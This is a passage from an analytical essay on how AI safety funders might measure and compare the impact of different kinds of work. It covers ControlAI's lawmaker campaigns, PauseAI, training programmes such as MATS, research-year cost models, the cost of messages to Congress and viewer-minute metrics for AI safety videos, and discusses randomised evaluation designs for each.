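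All eight comparators were well known and relatively successful. ControlAI's speed is more impressive because it kept up with strong campaigns, but the comparison is weak evidence on whether signatures lead to laws, because it leaves out campaigns that collected many signatures and achieved nothing. Even within this group, the number of supporters is a bad predictor of success. Zero Hour gained the support of 246 parliamentarians without getting its bill passed, while the People's Pledge had 87 MPs and contributed to the Brexit referendum. Campaigns can also lose supporters at an election. The Conservative Environment Network's membership fell to 49 MPs at the 2024 election, from a peak of more than 130.

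### Would the lawmakers have come round anyway?

lgonza and the co-author are open about most of these limits. They accept that sign-ups are not policy impact, and that they can't separate the merits of ControlAI's plan from its skill in carrying it out. They also don't know whether some signatories would have reached the same views unaided, given how much news coverage AI was getting. They still think it "clear" that ControlAI was the major contributor, because lawmakers had acknowledged the risk of extinction so strongly only in the UK.

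That argument works well for the signatures but less well for lawmakers' beliefs. Nobody signs a statement unless somebody presents it, and ControlAI's 30 supporters in Canada suggest that the method works outside the UK. But the UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023 and has a government institute that tests AI models, so its politicians may have been more inclined to worry already. And if nobody collects signatures in a country, the lack of them doesn't show that its lawmakers are less worried.

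The argument is very weak for government policy. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that by September 2026 ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. This is close to NC12, and ControlAI may have helped. But ministers had other reasons to act. In the June debate, the chair of the Commons science committee brought up the US government's recent decision to withdraw foreigners' access to one of Anthropic's models (Westminster Brief transcript). Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers also had at least 530 recorded meetings with the AI industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

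### Briefing lawmakers in random order

ControlAI could settle part of this cheaply. Its few staff can't brief every lawmaker at once, so they could choose at random whom to brief first. In Germany, for example, where its work is at an early stage, ControlAI could take 400 lawmakers it has not yet approached, invite a random 200 to a briefing now and wait six months before inviting the other 200. It could then compare the two groups' speeches, written questions and votes on AI. It couldn't use signatures as the outcome, because it would have asked only one group for them.

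The comparison has to include everyone invited, because those who accept were probably more interested already. With groups of this size, ControlAI would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 13% in the share of lawmakers who raise the subject in parliament. If a quarter of those invited attended, a rise that large would require the briefing to persuade about a third of attendees to raise the subject. That seems achievable for a campaign that gets nearly half of the people it meets to sign.

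However, lawmakers talk to one another, as ControlAI wants them to, and if the first group persuades the second, the experiment will understate the effect. ControlAI might also be unwilling to leave a committee chair's briefing to chance, but it could brief the few most important lawmakers first and keep them out of the lottery.

Political scientists have run experiments of this kind on real bills. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (Bergan, 2009), advocacy groups' supporters emailed randomly chosen New Hampshire legislators about smoke-free workplaces, which raised support in the resulting votes by roughly 20 percentage points. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) found that phone calls from constituents made Michigan lawmakers about 12 points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill. Direct lobbying did worse in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2024),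 which reported null effects from four experiments in two state legislatures.

None of this evidence applies directly to AI. A member of New Hampshire's lower house represents only about 3,500 people and may notice a handful of emails that a British MP's office would answer with a template. The null results are the more worrying ones for ControlAI, because it lobbies lawmakers directly. But most lawmakers know little about superintelligence, and a first briefing on a new subject may influence them more than another visit about a familiar one.

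### PauseAI and the missing constituency

PauseAI would predict, roughly, that emails from voters work better than visits from lobbyists. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 appeal for funds, da Rui and Fournes imagine a ControlAI expert briefing a member of the European Parliament. The member believes the expert but does nothing, because acting would use up political capital and her voters never mention AI. If many of them had been writing to her about it for six months, she could have acted on the same briefing and defended her decision to her colleagues. Da Rui and Fournes add that this constituency has to exist before a crisis, because a sudden chance to pass a law may be gone by the time anyone has organised.

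Da Rui and Fournes heard something similar from a real member, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with their position in February 2026 but asked for more public support. She is only one politician, and her request could also have been a polite way of declining. Da Rui and Fournes accept that countries reached a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency for it, but they think the rewards for pressing on with AI are much greater. ControlAI's results fit their account fairly well. Lawmakers signed under almost no public pressure, but signing commits them to little, and the campaign has yet to win a vote.

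PauseAI and ControlAI could together test whether hearing from voters makes a briefing more effective. PauseAI's tool Activoice lets supporters email their representatives in under a minute. PauseAI could direct those emails to a random half of the lawmakers ControlAI was about to brief, and the groups could then compare the two halves.

PauseAI has done a lot on less than $600,000 since 2023. It has national groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people apply to volunteer each month. Its German branch has briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag. Only a handful of people came to its first protest in May 2023. In February 2026, 300 people joined its march through London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. The BBC and *MIT Technology Review* covered the march.

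These are nearly all outputs, and the most important number, how many people take part, was missing until recently. PauseAI offers politicians a constituency they can "see and count", but da Rui and Fournes admit that it had no way of tracking participation before the first Activoice campaign. Attendance at the march is a poor substitute, because organisations concerned with AI's present-day harms helped to run it. One of PauseAI's Australian directors estimated that about half of the people who join there are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI. It would be more useful to know how many voters in each constituency had asked their representative for a pause, and how many of them asked again a year later.

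PauseAI's figures also leave out any harm. Some readers of the appeal complained about what they saw as personal attacks on other AI safety advocates by the head of PauseAI US, a separate organisation. One of them argued that the public will judge the two groups as one, whatever their legal status. If so, PauseAI may lose allies through conduct it doesn't control.

When the appeal came out, PauseAI had enough money to last until October 2026. It needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million a year to carry out its plans. Its SFF award of about $1.5 million would cover about 18 months of the larger budget. The award is also two and a half times the $600,000 PauseAI had spent in its whole existence. Unpaid volunteers did much of the earlier work, so its results are weak evidence about what more paid staff will add.

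### The letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI's UK branch organised an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in 2025. Sixty policymakers signed it. In covering the letter, *TIME* revealed that the company had not given the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. According to da Rui and Fournes, the company gave the Institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter.

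This sequence is more encouraging than advocates usually get, but it doesn't establish that the letter worked. The company may have been planning to grant access anyway, or the Institute may have pressed for it in private. If the chance of early access was 60% without the letter and 80% with it, there is a one in four chance that the letter caused the access that followed. If the chance without the letter was only 20%, that rises to three in four. Outsiders have no good way to choose between those figures.

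A funder could narrow the range by asking the Institute when the talks about Gemini 3 Pro began. PauseAI deserves little credit for the access if the talks were under way before the letter, but a good deal if company staff brought up the letter during them. The disclosure about Gemini 2.5 Pro is easier to attribute because it came out in the coverage of the letter.

### What animal advocates can check

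Animal advocates have faced the same problem and made more progress on it. Over the past decade or so, groups such as The Humane League have pressed hundreds of food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. At first the groups could only count promises, much as ControlAI counts signatures. But most of the promises had deadlines, so the groups could later check whether companies had kept them. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of these groups, has reported that companies kept about nine in ten of the promises that had fallen due.

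That figure depends heavily on companies' own reports, but official statistics provide a second check. The share of American hens living outside cages rose from under 10% in 2015 to about 40% in 2024. Some of the rise came from state laws, so even here it is hard to tell how much the campaigns caused. In *Corporate Campaigns Affect 9 to 120 Years of Chicken Life per Dollar Spent*, Rethink Priorities researcher Šimčikas (2019) compared the number of hens affected with what the campaigns had spent. The estimated range is wide, but even its lower end would impress most donors.

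AI campaigns can count pledges, but the pledges contain little that can be checked later. ControlAI's statement has no deadline and doesn't commit signatories to any specific action. The closest thing to a fulfilment rate is the count of 20 public statements, which would be 16% of signatories if each came from a different signatory. ControlAI could make the pledge easier to check by asking every signatory to put one written question to a minister within six months and publishing who did.

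The last step is much harder, because AI campaigns have no outcome they can count the way farm campaigns can count hens. Nobody knows how much a law like NC12 would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and no inspection could measure the reduction afterwards.

Plenty of animal advocacy has this problem too. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, estimates cost-effectiveness where it can count the animals affected. Where the benefits are too indirect to count, it relies more on the charity's theory of change and the evidence for each step. It has repeatedly recommended Wild Animal Initiative, a research group whose work may not help many animals for decades. Such a recommendation is still a judgement, but the evaluator publishes its reasoning, so donors who disagree can point to the step they think is wrong.

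## Can advocacy, training and research be compared in one unit?

AI safety funders have no common unit for comparing a letter-writing campaign with a research fellowship, whereas animal welfare funders can use the number of hens affected. Field-building comes closest to having such a unit, because funders have surveyed its results since 2020 and analysts have tried to convert those results into years of research.

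### What brought people into the field

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people about what had led them into "longtermist" work, which aims to protect the long-run future and includes much of AI safety. Rose (2021), who ran the survey, wanted to know which programmes, books and groups had helped them most. Staff and outside advisers picked people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. Of the 242 people invited, 217 took part, and many spent about three hours on the survey.

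Open Philanthropy then weighted the answers by how much good it expected each person's career to do. Two people with a weight of 50 counted as much as one with a weight of 100. This is reasonable in principle, since helping an outstanding researcher probably matters more than helping an average one. But the weights were advisers' guesses, and a few were so much higher than the rest that they could strongly affect the results.

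The results also depended on how the questions were worded. When the options were 34 named organisations, written works and groups, organisations got 60–70% of the credit. Their share fell to about 40% on another question, where respondents could also credit conversations with particular people.

As Rose acknowledges, the survey mostly collected success stories. Invitations were unlikely to reach people who had tried the field and left, or whom a student group had put off entirely. A group that recruited ten people and repelled twenty would therefore look the same as one that recruited ten and repelled nobody. Most of the influences also dated from 2015 to 2018, so respondents had to recall them years later.

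Open Philanthropy repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reports that 60% of them listed a programme the funder supported among their four biggest influences. University groups came first, with 25%, followed by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, with 20%. This is a strong result because the question was open-ended and people could hold any influence responsible, including "my partner", as some did. However, as Bergal notes, some respondents came through the programmes themselves, and all of them could see which funder was asking. 80,000 Hours, which did well in the survey, cites it in *AI safety fieldbuilding* as evidence that field-building works.

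Several programmes can also claim credit for the same person. Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal about a Harry Potter fan fiction, a summer camp, a student group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships. Counting Nanda once for each of the five would add five researchers to the total instead of one.

A list of influences also doesn't show how much difference each one made. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, "definitely wouldn't exist" without the MATS fellowship. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thought that knowing people at Oxford who worried about AI had perhaps brought her career forward by six months. Both influences would score the same on a top-four list.

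80,000 Hours used to award points for each career change it had influenced, with more points for changes it expected to do more good. It later switched to estimating how many additional years of high-impact work a person would do. Years are easier to interpret than points, but somebody still has to guess what the person would have done without 80,000 Hours' advice.

### What training programmes report

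MATS places aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that 446 fellows have taken part, that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. These outcomes are more useful than a count of courses taught, but MATS chooses from a very strong pool. It made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme, and many of those it chose might have found jobs in the field anyway.

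*Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit whose full title ends with "nobody has run the study", sets two tests for a placement. The first is whether the person would have got the job without the programme, and the second is whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows enter the field, and 50 would have done so anyway. If employers would have filled 20 of the other 30 jobs with equally good people, the programme has added ten people.

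MATS has more detailed data than its headline figures, but they don't fill this gap. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's selection process, uses an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. Only 123 people responded, roughly a quarter of all fellows, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. The analysis is also inconsistent about the share working at AI safety organisations. Its summary gives 50–80% or more, but its table shows at least 83% for every cohort.

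MATS could run a better study with records it already keeps. Its mentors rank their applicants, make offers to the top few and put the next few on a waiting list. MATS could track the 100 people who only just got offers and the 100 who only just missed out, who were probably almost as good. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 80% of the first group and 62% of the second entered the field. This would answer the audit's first question but not its second.

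Counting placements also gives every job in the field equal value. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, the programme listed three alumni as working on AI capabilities, including two at Anthropic whose work included pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Some funders would consider those careers harmful.

The 2023 survey provides very little evidence about BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses. Five respondents named the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course BlueDot grew out of. But the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when the course was new, and only six respondents named MATS.

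### Counting research-years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, commissioned the most explicit attempt to put field-building into one unit. Its analysts applied their model to undergraduates in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and to working researchers in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). They measured benefits in quality-adjusted research-years, by analogy with the quality-adjusted life-years that health economists use. The calculation has roughly five steps:

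1. Count the participants.
2. Estimate how much the programme raises each one's chance of doing AI safety research.
3. Multiply by the length of the career, with weights for the person's ability and the relevance of the research.
4. Discount research that will happen later.
5. Divide by the cost.

The table applies these steps to two made-up programmes. Each new researcher works for ten years and has the same quality weight.

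| | Undergraduate course | Workshop for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Participants | 100 | 40 |
| Added chance of a research career | 2 points | 2.5 points |
| Extra researchers | 2 | 1 |
| When they start | in four years | now |
| Research-years, no discount | 20 | 10 |
| Research-years, discounted 20% a year | 3.7 | 4.5 |

Without discounting, the course is twice as good as the workshop. If each year of research is worth 20% less than the year before, the workshop is better, and the order changes at a discount rate of about 16%. Changing the quality weight can also reverse the result. If the professional's work is three times as valuable as a former student's, the workshop scores 30 and the course 20, even without discounting.

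The Center's analysts recognised that the preference for research now over research later was crucial, and AI progress has made the choice harder. One commenter on Bergal's post expected that perhaps half of those entering the field in the next year would always lag behind AI systems at research. If human research stopped mattering in four years, the course in the table would be worth nothing. Someone replying to a similar question argued that people, including some students, often become useful within a year. That strengthens the case for programmes that place people quickly, but not for one whose graduates first need a doctorate.

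The second step is even more important, because the benefit is proportional to it. Measuring it directly would be expensive, since a trial would need about 2,200 students in the course and 2,200 outside it to detect a rise from 5% to 7% in the share who become researchers. One reader of the Center's model asked which inputs came from participants' feedback and which from the Center's own views. The distinction matters because both kinds of input look equally solid in a spreadsheet. The analysts wanted the models to support decisions without determining them.

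### The price of a vote in Congress

Michael Dickens, the donor who chose PauseAI US, has estimated what it costs to change a vote by writing to lawmakers. *Writing Your Representatives* (Dickens, 2025) starts from the New Hampshire and Michigan experiments on messages from constituents, but uses smaller effects than they found, to be cautious. It multiplies the effect of each message by the chance that a shift of that size would change the result, based on the margins of past votes in Congress. For Congress, it then scales up the number of messages by population and doubles it, because federal politicians hear from more people.

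The median estimate for Congress is 2.2 million messages, or $58 million, per changed outcome, with a 90% range of $4 million to $500 million. The Michigan estimate is far lower, at 17,000 messages, or $440,000. The model applies to ordinary campaigns, which have a small chance of changing a result. Dickens does not think anyone could buy a law by paying for that many messages.

Most of the cost is volunteers' time, at about $26 per message. Dickens assumed that everyone writes a personal letter, and estimated that form letters would take about a tenth of the time. If form letters worked equally well, the cost would fall to roughly $6 million. They probably work less well, though the New Hampshire experiment may have used them. Using the mean number of changed outcomes per dollar gives $17 million, less than a third of the median figure. The mean is the usual choice for expected value, but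 Dickens was uncomfortable that it makes an intervention look better when less is known about it.

The weakest step is extrapolating from a state legislature to Congress. Legislators in New Hampshire received about three emails each, while a member of Congress was getting 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013. In Michigan, calls had a slightly smaller effect on the votes of legislators who received 65 than on those of legislators who received 22 or 33. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason to doubt that more messages keep adding votes at the same rate.

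Dickens would rather spend $30 million on passing a federal version of California's or New York's AI safety law than on more alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. This may be right, but the model estimates only the cost of passing the law. Dickens made no estimate for the research and wrote that the comparison "just seems true to me".

### The price of attention

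Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, set out to build an equivalent of GiveWell for AI safety. They began with video because its audience is easy to measure. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

*views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment*

Audience quality is 1 for an average person and could reach a billion for a video watched only by the US president. Fidelity is how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the videos of Robert Miles, an AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the evaluator agrees with the message.

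Good channels came out at 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen calculated that YouTube or Super Bowl advertising buys about eight minutes per dollar before adjusting for quality, and that paying people the global average wage to watch would buy ten. These comparisons are useful because a channel that costs more per minute than advertising needs some other justification.

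The figures for individual channels are much less reliable. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and had a clear interest in the result, objected that the evaluators had his TikTok audience wrong by a factor of ten. Using his own data on viewing and cost raised their figure from 18 minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch insisted on including weeks of unpaid work in the cost, which lowered the figure to 160.

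Trazzi also disputed the quality weights. Abramovitch and Chen had given his TikTok clips a combined weight of 0.1, and he thought they deserved 1. With those weights, 160 minutes would count as either 16 or 160. Trazzi had first scored his clips twice as high, but halved the score after a critic questioned it. The evaluators also had little evidence for their weights. They rated Miles's audience highly partly because about 50 people, most of whom they met at two San Francisco gathering places, kept naming Miles first.

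Other commenters objected to the viewer-minute itself, because the first minute a person spends on AI risk probably matters more than the hundredth, and counting minutes favours long videos. Abramovitch replied that an hour with five or six million people would still be better than two minutes with 100 million. If every minute counted equally, an hour with 3.3 million people would match two minutes with 100 million. By giving a higher figure, Abramovitch accepted that later minutes are worth somewhat less.

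Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, argued for counting what viewers do. A video entirely about emailing politicians, by a small channel called Siliconversations, led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. Another video, with 1.4 million views, seems to have produced many fewer emails. Trazzi proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who act, then by scores for neglectedness and originality. Counting actions is an improvement, but the two scores add more guesses. Trazzi also pointed out that a count of emails would miss a viewer who changes career three years later.

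### Exchange rates

Suppose a fellowship adds a researcher for every $30,000 it spends, and each does the equivalent of ten years of average research. A donor with $1 million could then choose between these:

| Spending | What $1 million buys |
|---|---|
| Fellowship | 333 research-years |
| Videos | 150–300 million quality-adjusted viewer-minutes |
| Messages to Congress | a 1.7% chance of changing a vote's outcome |

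The fellowship's cost per research-year looks low because employers pay the salaries. Leaving that aside, the three options are equally good only if one changed outcome in Congress is worth about 19,000 research-years, and one research-year is worth 450,000 to 900,000 viewer-minutes. Nobody has evidence for either exchange rate. Across Dickens's range, the first rate would vary from 1,300 to 167,000 research-years per changed outcome.

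Some units can be converted into others. Dickens's estimate implies that 2,000 emails like those from the Siliconversations video would have about a one in 1,100 chance of changing a vote in Congress. That is generous, because the estimate is for messages about a particular bill, while ControlAI's form letter is about a general concern. At ControlAI's British rate of at least 1,000 emails per signature, the same emails would yield at most two signatures. But neither calculation estimates the effect on the risk from AI, so two funders could agree on every figure in the table and still make opposite grants. If one thinks a law would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and the other thinks 0.01, the first will value the same campaign a hundred times more highly.

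Users of Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model (2023) must state such guesses. The model compares projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction. For an AI project, users set the chance that it has no effect, the chance that any effect it has is harmful, and the size of the change in risk.

A hypothetical $1 million project has a 95% chance of doing nothing, a 4% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million, and a 1% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, it lowers the risk by three in 100 million. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, it saves 240 lives in expectation, at about $4,200 each. If extinction would also prevent 8 trillion future lives, the cost falls to about $4 per life.

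The size of the future can therefore determine whether AI safety ranks above malaria nets. But it cancels out when a funder compares two projects that both aim to prevent extinction, so that comparison depends on the probabilities. In the example, raising the chance of harm from 1% to 3% removes two-thirds of the benefit. Protest studies, signature counts and alumni surveys have not supplied these probabilities.

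### Is technical research measured any better?

Research is easier to measure than advocacy in one respect. A researcher who claims that a method makes a model less deceptive can test the model with and without it, and others can repeat the test. Advocates can't observe how the same parliament would have acted without their campaign. But it takes several more steps to get from a lower rate of deception in a test to a lower risk of catastrophe, and a donor usually has to decide before the experiment has happened.

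Research productivity is usually measured by outputs such as papers and citations. MATS fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations. Like the governance papers that funders readily support, these may be excellent or change nothing. A commenter on Bergal's post thought that most current alignment research was useless and that people in AI safety do good mainly by helping others understand the situation. On that view, a research-year is the wrong unit even for measuring researchers' impact.

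Expert judgement is the main alternative, and a funder could test how consistent it is. Suppose one group of experts picked the better proposal in each of many pairs, and a second group made the same choice 75% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the experts would share some sense of which proposals are promising. They could still be wrong, because the test would compare their opinions with each other, not with what the research later achieved.

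The evidence for research and advocacy therefore differs less than their reputations suggest. Research has better evidence at the early steps, but nobody has measured the effect of either on the risk. Bergal, whose team gave away more than $150 million for field-building in 2025, admits having no rigorous method for comparing that work with research or policy. The argument for field-building is that recruiting one equally talented friend for life almost doubles a person's own impact. That is plausible, but it assumes the friend's later work is valuable.

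### Are rough models worth having?

Funders compare different kinds of work whether or not they write the comparison down. Coefficient Giving tells outside donors that it can typically find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety spending of Good Ventures, its main funder. It may well be right, since Good Ventures is badly placed to support some good projects. Calculating such a ratio requires a common measure, even if it exists only in a grantmaker's head. Publishing the model lets other people find its mistakes. Trazzi could correct a tenfold error in his viewing figures because Abramovitch and Chen had published them.

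Funders can also use models to find out which disagreements matter. Two funders who argue about the undergraduate course may discover that they agree about its students but disagree about how long human research will remain useful, in which case they can stop arguing about the course.

The main danger is that people repeat a number after forgetting where it came from. Mox, a San Francisco venue, advertised a fellowship for 20 new video creators by claiming that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 viewer-minutes. That figure is an average for existing channels, so it is weak evidence of what 20 beginners would achieve. Abramovitch and Chen had warned that their averages were no substitute for estimates of the effect of additional spending.

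Any unit used to allocate funding also changes behaviour. Creators paid by the viewer-minute would make longer videos, and fellowships paid by the placement would choose people who were about to get jobs anyway. Scoring by research-years would push a funder away from advocacy altogether, because a successful campaign for a law may produce none.
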